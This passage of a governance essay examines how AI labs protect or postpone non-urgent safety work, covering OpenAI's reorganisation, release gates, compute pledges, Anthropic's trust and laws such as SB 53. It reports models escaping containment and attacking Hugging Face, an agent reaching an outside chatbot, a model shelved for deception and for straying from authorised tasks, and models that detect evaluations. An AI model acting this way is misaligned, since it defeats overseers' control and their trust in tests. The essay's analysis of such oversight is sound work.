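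OpenAI disputed this the next day. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said. The spokesperson said the leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Constantin added the denial to the article and acknowledged that The Next Web, which published it, should have asked OpenAI for comment first. At that point the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

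The two accounts describe nearly the same arrangement and differ mainly on whether it is still a team. Constantin worries that no single team now sees all the risks together. OpenAI says Jain sees them all, but that answers the concern only if Jain has time to compare biological risks with cyber risks while also handling launches and incidents.

OpenAI had given a similar description earlier, when the preparedness team's second leader, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, moved to other work. According to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, a spokesperson said that several teams shared the preparedness work. The first leader had moved to research on AI reasoning. Gizmodo lists further departures among OpenAI's safety leaders, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems. Each new leader has to learn the job, which is a particular problem for work that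 takes years.

A reorganisation can also help safety work. Holmes raised this possibility in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* in 2024, when OpenAI moved the Superalignment researchers into its wider research group. Specialists who work beside the people training a model may hear about a problem sooner than a separate team would.

The public evidence therefore shows that OpenAI changed who was responsible for the work, but not that staff stopped or delayed it. The number of risk assessments staff finished on time before and after July would help show whether they did.

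### Safeguards before release

A few weeks before the reorganisation, models that OpenAI was still testing escaped onto the internet and launched an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Launch reports and pre-launch tests mostly protect the people who will use a finished product. While staff are still testing a model, no launch forces anyone to finish its safeguards, although the model may already be able to do harm.

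In September, a research model at OpenAI gained limited internet access, as the company acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). OpenAI then began running frontier training with no live internet access. That step doesn't seem to require a scientific breakthrough, although containment is perhaps so difficult that nobody could have closed every gap over the summer. The company may have considered the step earlier and decided it would slow research too much, or its leaders may not have considered it until the second incident.

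After resigning in October 2026, David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, criticised the company for failing to contain its models. He had supervised the safety reports for 12 launches and led the drafting of OpenAI's current policy on catastrophic risks, according to *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿.

In an essay for The Atlantic, Robinson blamed OpenAI's culture more than any missing rule. Robinson said colleagues "try to make good choices" but the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants*).

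Robinson agrees that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", as quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). The company looks for problems and improves its safeguards in response. But this approach "guarantees periodic failures", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), and the failures grow as the models become more capable. Trial and error resembles the ad hoc problem solving in Rahmandad's model, which can serve a firm well as long as each problem is easy to fix. Robinson wants labs to copy nuclear plants, which plan slowly and use layers of backup so that one mistake can't cause a disaster.

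OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. It also said it was making sure its models didn't become more capable than it could safely manage.

Robinson is a better witness than an anonymous source because Robinson used a real name and saw a dozen launches from inside. However, a complaint that a lab took too little care is harder to check than a missed date. 爱范儿 reports that some critics want people who resign from AI labs for reasons of conscience to disclose their shareholdings, because it is easier to speak up once you are rich. Wealth may explain why someone feels able to leave, but it doesn't make their criticism wrong. Anyone who still holds shares could also lose money if their criticism damages the company.

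Robinson also describes an optimistic assumption that problems will get solved, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Trout likewise lists overconfidence among the biases to expect in a young industry full of start-ups. Overconfidence would be a cause of delay separate from limited attention, as it seems to have been at the fast-growing banks.

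### How well the explanations fit

The ratings in this table are judgements based on the public evidence.

| Case | Limited attention | Missing slack | Self-reinforcing delay | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 20 percent pledge | Weak | Strong | Some | Some |
| Short tests before OpenAI's launches | Some | Some | Some | Strong |
| Late safety documents | Strong | Weak | Weak | Some |
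| Anthropic's policy change | Weak | Weak | Weak | Strong |
| OpenAI's preparedness reorganisation | Some | Unclear | Some | Unclear |
| Robinson's account of OpenAI | Strong | Some | Some | Some |

The 20 percent pledge and Anthropic's policy are the two cases with the best evidence about how leaders decided. In both, leaders knew about the work and chose not to protect it. A reminder or a fixed place on the agenda would probably not have changed either decision. Self-reinforcing delay is the hardest explanation to test, because outsiders would need to follow one team's skills and workload for months. The Superalignment team may be an example, since it lost its most influential member, then struggled even more to get chips, and then lost its other leader.

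The table probably makes deliberate choices look more common than they are. When a manager refuses a request or a company rewrites a policy, someone remembers it or can point to a document, but there is no such evidence to leak when nobody ever raises the emergency plan at a meeting.

### When OpenAI stopped work

OpenAI has also accepted costly delays for safety. On August 18, 2026, it announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*, August 2026). From September 20 to October 1, it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. During that pause, news broke that it had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October.

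Jain said GPT-6.1 Astra fell short of company standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

These decisions are evidence against the simplest competition explanation, that a lab never accepts delays while rivals are close. They fit better with the view that safety is good for business, since a company that cared only about profit might also have shelved a deceptive model.

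The September pause directly followed an incident, as Ocasio's idea of stimulus-driven attention would predict. The August pause came within weeks of the attack on Hugging Face and during public criticism of the reorganisation. That timing suggests the August pause was a reaction to events, but doesn't prove it.

The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra looks more like the result of a standing rule. OpenAI tests models before launch whether or not anything has gone wrong, and this one failed. But the decision became public during a pause, after a summer of incidents, when executives were already thinking about safety and may have been stricter than usual. To separate the two influences, one would need to see what OpenAI does when a model narrowly fails the same tests after a quiet year. Studies of other firms suggest that leaders' attention to safety will have faded by then unless it is sustained by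 rules such as the ones on safety cases and reviews that OpenAI introduced in November 2026.

None of the three decisions is good evidence about how labs handle non-urgent safety work. Leaders can pause training or shelve a model with one order, and they have an obvious reason to do it when a model has just escaped or failed a test. An emergency plan takes more than one order to produce, and leaders have no equally obvious reason to start one. A pause can still free people for non-urgent work, and OpenAI's tighter containment suggests that some of its engineers used the time this way.

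### A comparison of four companies

*Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) looks for a common pattern at Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. Frimpong uses "ethics suppression" to mean ethical oversight that exists formally but has little influence on decisions. It differs from ethics washing, in which a company adopts ethical language mainly for its image, because the leaders may be sincere.

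Frimpong read company policies, public statements, press reports and academic work, and coded them for what oversight existed, how much authority it had, how its influence changed, how strong the competition was, and whether staff could escalate concerns. Frimpong concludes that competitive pressure can weaken oversight even at companies with well-developed rules.

The conclusion is plausible, but the method can't test it. Frimpong selected only companies that faced strong competition and had already had a public controversy or dispute over AI ethics. Without companies that lacked one or the other for comparison, the study can't show whether competition and controversy go together.

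Some of the evidence also predates the competition that is supposed to explain it. Google's disputes with the ethics researchers Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell peaked in 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT's release intensified the race. The study also relies partly on a 2018 source for the risks of Meta's Llama models, which first appeared in 2023.

Frimpong found less visible conflict at Microsoft, but the study still treats the company as a sign that even mature oversight is at risk. If both conflict and its absence support the theory, it is hard to say what would count against it.

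Frimpong acknowledges that one researcher did all the coding, that the study used no interviews or internal records, and that the findings describe visible patterns, not companies' intentions. The study is more useful as a list of things to look for, such as shorter reviews, responsibility split among too many departments, and ethics staff who can advise but not stop a launch. A researcher with access to one lab's internal records could check for each of these.

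### What leaks and resignations leave out

People who speak about a lab are a skewed sample of its staff. Contented employees have little reason to call a journalist, which makes the record look worse, but fear can keep critics quiet, which makes it look better. Kahn reported that until 2024, departing OpenAI employees had to sign agreements that let the company take back their vested shares if they criticised it. Altman said that he hadn't known about the provision and that OpenAI had never enforced it, but people who signed couldn't have been sure that it wouldn't be enforced.

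OpenAI also dismissed three safety researchers in the autumn of 2026, saying they had mishandled sensitive information. Joshua Achiam, its former chief futurist, replied that outsiders couldn't judge the decision without knowing what kind of information was involved. Even if the dismissals were justified, other employees may now be more reluctant to talk, so a drop in leaks next year would be weak evidence that OpenAI is keeping its promises.

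Resignations are an even rougher guide to postponed work because people leave for many reasons. Tech Brew (2026) counted at least four prominent departures from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in one week in February. One researcher objected to advertising in ChatGPT. Another, at Anthropic, wrote of constant pressure to "set aside what matters most" and planned to study poetry. Departures for any reason can still reduce a lab's capacity for safety work. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said that resignations had decimated the company's AGI safety staff (Fortune, 2024).

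Some witnesses have a stake in the outcome. The New Yorker's investigation drew on notes that Dario Amodei took while working at OpenAI, and Amodei now runs its main rival. Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI put employees under oath, but Musk also had a competing lab. He complained mainly that OpenAI's leaders had enriched themselves at the expense of a charity, so the jury's verdict for OpenAI, reported in KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026), is little help in judging whether safety work slipped.

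The same event can also appear in several sources that look independent. Two watchdog groups compiled *The OpenAI Files*, which raised concerns about the company's safety culture, from legal documents, press coverage and insiders' accounts (Fortune, 2025). Frimpong's study also relies on press coverage. If both cite an article based on one unhappy employee's account, that employee is still the only source for the event.

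Labs that publish detailed plans also give people more to criticize. If one lab breaks two of its 20 dated promises and another breaks one of two, journalists have twice as many broken promises to report at the first lab, even though it kept 90 percent of its promises and the second kept half. When Anthropic changed its policy and withdrew its promise to hold back models, the change attracted attention partly because the old policy had promised so much.

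Outsiders also rarely see leaders' calendars, agendas or refused requests, which would be the best evidence for choosing between the explanations. A lab's minutes, for example, could show whether its executives rejected a security upgrade or never discussed it. Even the independent investigation into the events behind Altman's 2023 dismissal produced no written report, according to Tech Brew.

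## Which commitments inside a company protect this work?

OpenAI promised 20 percent of its compute to the Superalignment team, but the team still had to ask senior managers for extra chips, and the managers could refuse each request without cancelling the promise. Under a structural commitment, staff don't need these repeated approvals. They do the work unless someone with authority stops it, so it isn't delayed when leaders are busy, and a reluctant leader has to refuse openly.

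Companies mostly protect this work by reserving resources for it, holding a model back until staff finish it, giving it to someone outside the product teams, or putting it on a fixed calendar. Each commitment deals with a different cause of delay. These commitments are weakest against competition, because the executives who feel pressure from rivals can usually change them.

### Reserved compute and staff

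A reserve sets aside capacity that product teams can't use. A compute floor, for example, keeps a minimum share of chips for safety researchers only. Protected headcount stops managers from moving security engineers to a launch. Reserves help most at a lab whose leaders want the work done but never have anyone free to do it.

OpenAI similarly requires automated monitoring whenever models above a stated capability use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the monitoring systems, which watch for behaviour such as data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. They need roughly 20 percent as much compute as the model activity they cover. If OpenAI doubles that activity, it has to find about twice as much compute for monitoring, without any team having to ask for it.

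In the same post, OpenAI says it is investing "aggressively" in alignment but gives no share or amount for longer-range research. The company did put safety and alignment jobs first in the queue when it moved paused work onto more secure systems in August. This is an easy form of reserve to maintain, since other teams lose something only when there is a shortage.

To protect non-urgent safety work, a lab has to reserve staff for that work specifically, because urgent safety work can take up the time of a general safety staff. Suppose a lab promises to keep 40 people on safety, and a run of launches needs 35 of them for testing. The lab has kept its promise, but only five people are left for all the work without a deadline.

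### Release gates

A release gate is a rule that keeps a model from moving forward until staff finish specified work. It gives that work a deadline, because everyone who wants the model launched now needs the safeguard finished. For example, a product manager who has never asked how model weights are protected will check on progress every week if that work is holding up a launch.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to sufficiently reduce the risks of a model that reaches the "High" capability threshold before releasing it. A model that reaches the "Critical" threshold needs strong safeguards even during development.

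OpenAI tightened its safety checks after its models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. Before a model moves to the next stage, a safety review must assess both the model and its safeguards, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report.

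During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring, because it doesn't yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. Before employees use a model for real work, OpenAI tests its alignment and how easily staff can monitor it, because the model can then reach the internet, the company's source code and its internal messages. OpenAI runs more tests for a public release, and outside testers examine the most capable models.

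The review before internal use gives staff a deadline for some safeguards before a launch date is set. But it would not have stopped the July attack, because the main model involved was still in research. OpenAI is developing safety cases for that stage. A safety case is a written, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes making structured safety documentation a condition for continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

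A safety case requires a company to show evidence that a model is safe before it moves forward, whereas a capability threshold holds a model back only if a test shows that it is dangerous. This requirement should help non-urgent work, because someone has to produce the evidence in advance. But OpenAI accepts that its arguments can't yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, and in September it called safety cases an "aspirational north star". It was still working on a framework for them then, so there is little record to judge them by.

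Capability thresholds have more of a track record, and it is mixed. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) reported in July that the attack might mean OpenAI had crossed its Critical threshold. OpenAI's policy at that point was to "halt further development" until it had specified strong enough safeguards. On August 7, OpenAI decided that a different model, Astra, might have reached the threshold, and it confirmed this on September 1 in *Path to Astra*.

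The threshold did lead the company to require its strictest security for Astra, which left many training and evaluation jobs paused. But eight weeks passed between the attack and the first confirmed crossing of the threshold, and the company itself judged whether a halt was due, even though it would bear the losses from one.

A gate also protects only what falls within its scope. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the company's released models, but it covers internally used models only in some cases. Executives can override or rewrite gates. OpenAI leaders make up the group that recommends safeguards under the Preparedness Framework, and the company's top leadership can reject the group's advice. Anthropic gave up its promise to hold back models when it changed its policy in February 2026.

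### Owners outside the product line

A risk officer, an internal auditor or a board committee can keep an issue on the agenda because raising it is their job. This mainly helps when attention is limited, but it may also help when leaders are overconfident, as they seem to have been at the fast-growing banks.

OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee that can delay a release until the company resolves safety concerns, according to OpenAI's *Paris Summit Update on Voluntary Commitments* (2025). Not For Private Gain's *Sept 2026 update* (2026) quotes court testimony from the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay". Kolter said the committee had also asked for more information before final reviews on many other occasions. This is fairly good evidence that the committee is more than a formality, but it concerns releases,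 which already have everyone's attention.

Banks provide better evidence on whether an owner needs power as well as a title. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2013) scored risk management at more than 70 of the largest listed US banks. A bank scored higher if it had a chief risk officer, if that officer was a senior executive and among the five highest paid, and if the officer's pay was close to the chief executive's. It also scored higher if the board's risk committee had relevant experience and met often.

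Banks with higher scores before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans during it, earned higher profits and share returns, and were less exposed to extreme losses. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year also predicted smaller extreme losses in the next. A cautious bank may both pay its risk officer well and turn down bad loans, so the officers probably account for only part of these results.

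Reporting lines seem to matter too. *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) found that banks did better in the crisis if the risk officer reported to the board rather than the chief executive. A lab probably gains very little by appointing a head of risk who is paid like a middle manager and reports to the head of product.

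A bank's risk officer can point to thousands of past loans that went bad, while a lab's head of risk often has to argue about a failure that has never happened. With less evidence to cite, the lab's head of risk may depend even more on their standing in the company.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a less direct owner of this work because it does not review models itself. Instead, it generally elects a majority of the company's board. It has five trustees, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, and Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that they can also remove the directors they elect.

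The trustees come from varied fields. Anthropic (2026) announced in July that Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US central bank, was joining, and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reported another appointment in October. The company's board also has a safety and risk committee. In October its members were the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*

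Because the trust, rather than ordinary shareholders, chooses these directors, they can press for non-urgent work even in a bad quarter. But the trust can't order a security upgrade or give a team more chips. It has to choose directors who will ask about such work, and those directors have to get the executives to act.

The trust has also been slow to fill a board seat. Before the share sale, it could choose four of the board's seven directors. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) notes that one of the trust's directors resigned in May and that the seat was still empty in early October. For about five months, the trust had therefore chosen only three of the six sitting directors, and the chief executive could break a tie, so it lacked the majority it was entitled to. The trustees could presumably have filled the seat at any time, but this work, though important, had no deadline.

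Shareholders can also change the trust. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by lawyers who helped design the trust, calls it a "modest experiment". It explains that a large enough majority of stockholders can amend the trust's powers, and that the required majority grows over time. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* points out that such a change doesn't need the trustees' consent. The trust agreement was still not public in October 2026, so outsiders couldn't calculate how hard it would be to overrule the trustees. Mowshowitz expects the founders to run the company for as long as enough of them stay, and the trust to take over only after that.

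Legal power may also protect this work less than it seems to. OpenAI's nonprofit board had full authority to dismiss Altman and did so in November 2023, but he was back within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft. Directors chosen by Anthropic's trust could face similar pressure if they delayed a valuable model, and Kahn reports that the share sale was expected to increase the strain on the company's governance.

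### Calendars and drills

Leaders' attention to safety fades after an incident. A good way to counter this is to schedule safety work on fixed dates, whether or not anything has gone wrong. For example, a board can discuss model theft every March. A lab can also schedule emergency exercises, or regular risk reports like those Anthropic now promises.

OpenAI has partly automated one drill. 日本時事新聞 reports that the company's strongest models continually try to break out of the isolated environment in which it does its research. Because the attempts are continual, no executive has to remember to schedule the next one. However, the drill tests only the environment's security, not the people who have to respond when it fails.

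An incident on September 20 shows why staff need practice too. An agent in training used a badly configured internet address service to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitors detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later. Staff then took about two and a half hours to stop the job. Under the rule OpenAI had announced in August, for the most serious alerts, staff were expected to pause the activity if they couldn't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. If this alert was in that class, they missed the limit by about two hours.

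By November OpenAI could cut off a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. That speed would have helped little in September if staff spent most of the time working out what had happened and who should decide. A drill would let them practice both. OpenAI has also automated one of these decisions, so a job now stops if the monitors detect that a model has reached the internet.

### Policies on paper

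A routine can survive for years after people stop taking it seriously. In eight hospitals around the world, the death rate after surgery fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent when staff began using a short safety checklist, as Haynes and colleagues reported in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (2009). Ontario, Canada, then pushed all its hospitals to adopt checklists.

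*Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals before and after the checklists were introduced. The death rate fell from 0.71 to 0.65 percent, a change small enough to be chance, even though the hospitals reported using the checklists in the vast majority of operations. Some surgical teams may have ticked the boxes without having the conversations the checklist was meant to start. Ontario's hospitals also had fewer deaths to begin with, so they had less to gain.

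Companies sometimes adopt a policy and barely use it. *Substance and Symbolism in CEOs' Long-Term Incentive Plans* (Westphal and Zajac, 1994) followed 570 of the largest US corporations over two decades. Many announced pay plans that would reward their chief executives for long-term results, then made little or no use of them. *The Symbolic Management of Stockholders* (Westphal and Zajac, 1998) found that share prices tended to rise when a firm announced such a plan, even if the firm never put it into effect.

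A lab may get most of the credit for a safety commitment on the day of the announcement. After that, the work costs money and earns little praise. A risk report that no director reads would satisfy the policy without protecting anyone, and so would a safety case that staff write after executives have decided to release the model.

One useful sign that a commitment protects this work is that it has changed a decision. If a review has approved 20 models in a row without a delay or a new safeguard, either all the models were ready or the review is a formality. Kolter's two formal requests are therefore more informative than the committee's written powers.

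### Five tests of strength

The failures above suggest five questions to ask about any internal commitment:

- Does it act by default? A job that stops automatically is safer than one that staff are "expected" to stop, and a researcher with reserved chips is better placed than one who has to apply for them.
- Is the trigger measurable? "Before the model can give real help to a weapon builder" leaves room for months of argument. "Before anyone outside the research environment uses the model" leaves very little.
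- Does someone outside the product line own it? That person needs enough standing to be heard and should not depend on the product chief for promotion.
- What does reversal cost? A chief executive can quietly drop an internal target in an afternoon. Changing a published policy brings questions from staff and journalists, and changing a company charter may need a shareholder vote.
- Can outsiders see a breach? If they can't, the other protections depend on the honesty and memory of people inside the lab.

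The main weakness of labs' internal commitments is usually that nobody outside the company can both learn of a breach and do something about it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compared six arrangements for governing AI and described the labs' voluntary commitments as the weakest design. It rated the US regulator of medical devices strong on accountability, because the regulator publishes summaries of its decisions, hears challenges to them and can withdraw a product. These are one researcher's ratings.

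The tests measure how well a commitment holds, not whether it is worth having, since a lab could have an unbreakable rule that requires a useless evaluation.

### Ten percent of which compute?

Suppose a lab promises 10 percent of its compute to safety, and its compute doubles every six months. The promise could mean 10 percent of what the lab has today, or 10 percent of what it has each quarter. In the table, the lab starts with 100 units of compute.

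| Time | Total compute | 10 percent of today's stock | Its share of the total | 10 percent of each quarter's stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 100 | 10 | 10% | 10 |
| 3 months | 141 | 10 | 7.1% | 14 |
| 6 months | 200 | 10 | 5% | 20 |
| 9 months | 283 | 10 | 3.5% | 28 |
| 1 year | 400 | 10 | 2.5% | 40 |
| 2 years | 1,600 | 10 | 0.6% | 160 |

After a year, safety researchers get 2.5 percent of the lab's compute under the first reading and four times as much under the second. After two years, they get 16 times as much under the second reading as under the first. Yet two labs, one following each reading, could have issued the same announcement and would have been impossible to tell apart on the first day.

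The difference between the two readings grows slowly at first. Over the first four quarters, safety researchers get 40 units under the first reading and about 72 under the second, so a team that is still hiring might not complain. Over the next four quarters, they get 40 under the first and about 290 under the second. By then, the executives would have to take a large amount of compute from other teams to restore the original share.

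Even the second reading is ambiguous. If the lab meant only its research compute, and research uses 60 percent of the total, safety gets 24 units after a year instead of 40. The lab might also count testing new products as safety work, or give safety researchers its oldest chips. A clear promise would specify the period, the pool of compute, how to measure it and which projects qualify.

### The pledge and the gate compared

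The ratings below are judgements of how well the pledge of 10 percent of today's compute and a release gate like OpenAI's do on the five tests.

| Test | Compute pledge | Release gate |
|---|---|---|
| Acts by default? | No, if researchers have to request chips | Yes, the model waits for the review |
| Measurable trigger? | Yes, once the lab defines its terms | Partly, since experts can disagree about a threshold |
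| Owner outside the product line? | No, the same executives allocate all the chips | Partly, because a board committee can delay a release |
| Costly to reverse? | No, growth shrinks the share without any decision | Somewhat, because the policy is public |
| Visible breach? | Hardly | Partly, since outsiders see releases but not internal use |

The gate is clearly stronger than the pledge, but it protects only the work it names. It can force staff to finish a safeguard for the next threshold, but it does nothing for a three-year alignment project that no review covers. Only the pledge could support that project, although it is weak.

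A lab could make the pledge much stronger without raising the percentage. It could apply the 10 percent to each quarter's compute and set its scheduling software to reserve those chips for safety researchers, so they wouldn't have to request them. The board's safety committee could be responsible for approving any exceptions, and the lab could publish the amount used every quarter. Executives who wanted the chips for a launch would then have to ask the committee, and the exception would appear in the next report.

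The commitment would still be hard to verify in full. Gan notes that cloud providers can tell whether a job is training a model or serving customers, but that separating safety research from capability research is harder. An outside checker could confirm that the lab had set aside 10 percent and still not know how much of it went to real safety research.

### The cost of fixed shares

Reserving resources for safety can waste some of them, because chips may sit idle when researchers have no experiment ready, even in a week when the company is turning customers away. That waste may still be worth accepting. In Gan's model, discussed earlier, giving safety a fixed share of resources was less efficient than spending heavily on it at the start, but far better than leaving it at 5 percent.

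The earlier queueing example illustrates how large the waste could be. When urgent work filled 90 percent of the executive's time and always came first, urgent tasks took 10 days on average and non-urgent tasks, which needed another 5 percent, took 200. If the executive strictly reserves 7 percent of working time for non-urgent tasks, those tasks take 50 days on average, but urgent ones take 33, and almost 30 percent of the reserved time goes unused.

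A more flexible rule does better. If the executive never sits idle while any task is waiting, they can finish non-urgent tasks in the same 50 days and urgent ones in about 18. Urgent work still slows down because the total hours are fixed, but by much less.

A lab can therefore lend out reserved resources when nobody needs them, as long as they come back automatically. This is fairly easy with chips, because scheduling software can return them as soon as a safety researcher submits a job. It is much harder with people, so strict reserves make more sense for staff than for compute. A security engineer who joins a launch team for a month can't switch back every time a safety task arrives, and managers at many firms never send such people back at all.

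### Effort follows the test

A gate can take effort away from work that it doesn't measure. The economists Holmström and Milgrom showed in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991) that people with several tasks will shift their effort to the ones that are easy to measure if their employer rewards only those. Suppose a safety team has five people on pre-launch tests and five on long-range research. If a new gate means that a failed test delays a billion-dollar launch, managers may move three of the researchers to testing, which leaves two on long-range research.

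Staff may also train a model to pass the tests at the gate without making it much safer. Rost points out that recent models can detect an evaluation and adjust their behaviour, so a pass may be weaker evidence of safety than it seems, even when staff haven't trained the model for the tests.

A lab can make this harder by changing its tests and keeping some of them secret from the people who train the model. It can also bring in outsiders who choose their own questions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names four organisations that will assess its alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. These measures don't bring researchers back to work that no test covers. Besides the gate, the lab needs a reserve of protected staff large enough that a launch can't absorb them all.

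### Can a separate team keep its influence?

Independence also has drawbacks. A safety team separate from the people who train models may hear about problems late, and those people may come to see safety as someone else's job. The Superalignment team had its own leaders and mission, but it lost influence after its most influential member fell out with the chief executive. These problems are a serious objection to any plan that only creates another safety department.

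Evidence from banks suggests that risk officers' standing within the company matters more than their separation from the business. High-scoring risk officers were senior executives who could take part in the main decisions. After the Columbia accident, NASA's technical authority sat outside the shuttle programme's management. Its engineers got their objections heard, but the head of the agency could still overrule them.

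Labs could have safety researchers work within the training team while a head of risk who reports to the board decides their pay and promotion. The researchers would attend the team's meetings and see its results every day. Having two bosses causes friction, and researchers may still go easy on colleagues they like. But if the training team wanted a researcher for a launch, its manager would have to ask the head of risk.

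## What can laws, audits and joint agreements add?

A company that creates a head of risk role can abolish it just as easily. A law is harder for executives to change, and it also applies to their rivals.

A law that applies to every lab can reduce how much a lab loses by delaying a launch. The hypothetical security upgrade was worth $60 million to the lab, but doing it on time would have delayed a launch and cost $100 million. Suppose $70 million of that was business lost to rivals that launched first. If a law made every lab do the same upgrade by the same date, no rival would get ahead, and the cost would fall to $30 million. The lab would then have good reason to do the upgrade even without a fine.

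Outside rules can set deadlines that busy leaders can't move, and can let outsiders see when a lab misses one. But they help non-urgent work only if the deadlines or inspections cover that work. For example, a law that requires only a report before each launch gives the lab more urgent work.

### Three laws and two pledges

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to test them, reduce "systemic" (very large-scale) risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The *Code of Practice* (2025) turns these duties into ten safety and security commitments. Signing the code is voluntary, but the Act applies to companies either way. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused.

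California's SB 53 covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, and most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing on changes that brought it close to SB 53. That month, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, so courts could still narrow both laws.

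The White House Accord on Super Intelligence and the Paris Call are voluntary. According to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories of the Paris Call, while Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026) gives six countries and ten companies. Both include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call.

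| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | Who has to follow it | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its code | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Providers of the most advanced models sold in the EU | 3 percent of worldwide annual sales, or €15 million if that is more |
| SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Mainly large frontier developers | $1 million per violation |
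| RAISE Act | Due to take effect in January 2027 | Large frontier developers | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| White House Accord | Signed September 29, 2026 | Six companies that signed | None |
| Paris Call | Signed November 9, 2026 | Governments and companies that signed | None |

The EU rules give providers more time to bring older models into compliance, with a deadline of August 2, 2027 for those released before August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

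The maximum fines differ greatly. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $1 million about every 11 minutes. A lab that would lose $100 million by delaying a launch won't delay it to avoid a single $1 million fine, though it may still care about being sued by a state. The European maximum for a lab with $30 billion in annual sales is $900 million, and the European Commission can also restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. However, maximum fines are a poor guide to actual ones, and the Commission has been able to impose these fines for only four months.

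### Staff, reports and responsibility

None of the five instruments sets a minimum number of safety staff or a minimum share of compute. Signatories of the EU code commit to define who is responsible for systemic risks at every level of the company and to give those people "appropriate resources". Under the code's detailed measures, these include staff, money, information and compute. The Paris Call contains a similar promise of "adequate resources" and independent oversight. A lab can defend almost any budget as adequate, but a European regulator can at least ask it to justify that budget.

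The accord is more specific about roles. Its signatories agree to monitor their models, bring in outside auditors and "empower an internal team" to check that the controls work, according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*. The internal team and the auditors both send reports to the board committee. This would make internal audit and board oversight permanent parts of the company.

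SB 53 does more to change what reaches a lab's leaders. A large developer must give employees an anonymous way to report serious dangers and pass those reports to its officers and directors at least every quarter. An engineer whose worry would otherwise stop at a manager's weekly report now has another route to the board. The developer must also send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally, by default every three months or on another reasonable schedule it sets.

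SB 53 gives labs 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The RAISE Act allows 72 hours, and the EU code allows between two and 15 days depending on the harm. To meet these deadlines, labs need someone ready to judge an incident and write the report, so even a reporting rule requires some preparation.

### Publishing a plan and carrying it out

A duty to publish a plan lets outsiders compare labs' promises, but a lab could meet it with a document that nobody inside follows. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, implement it and comply with it. The law also bars them from making materially false or misleading statements about how well they follow it.

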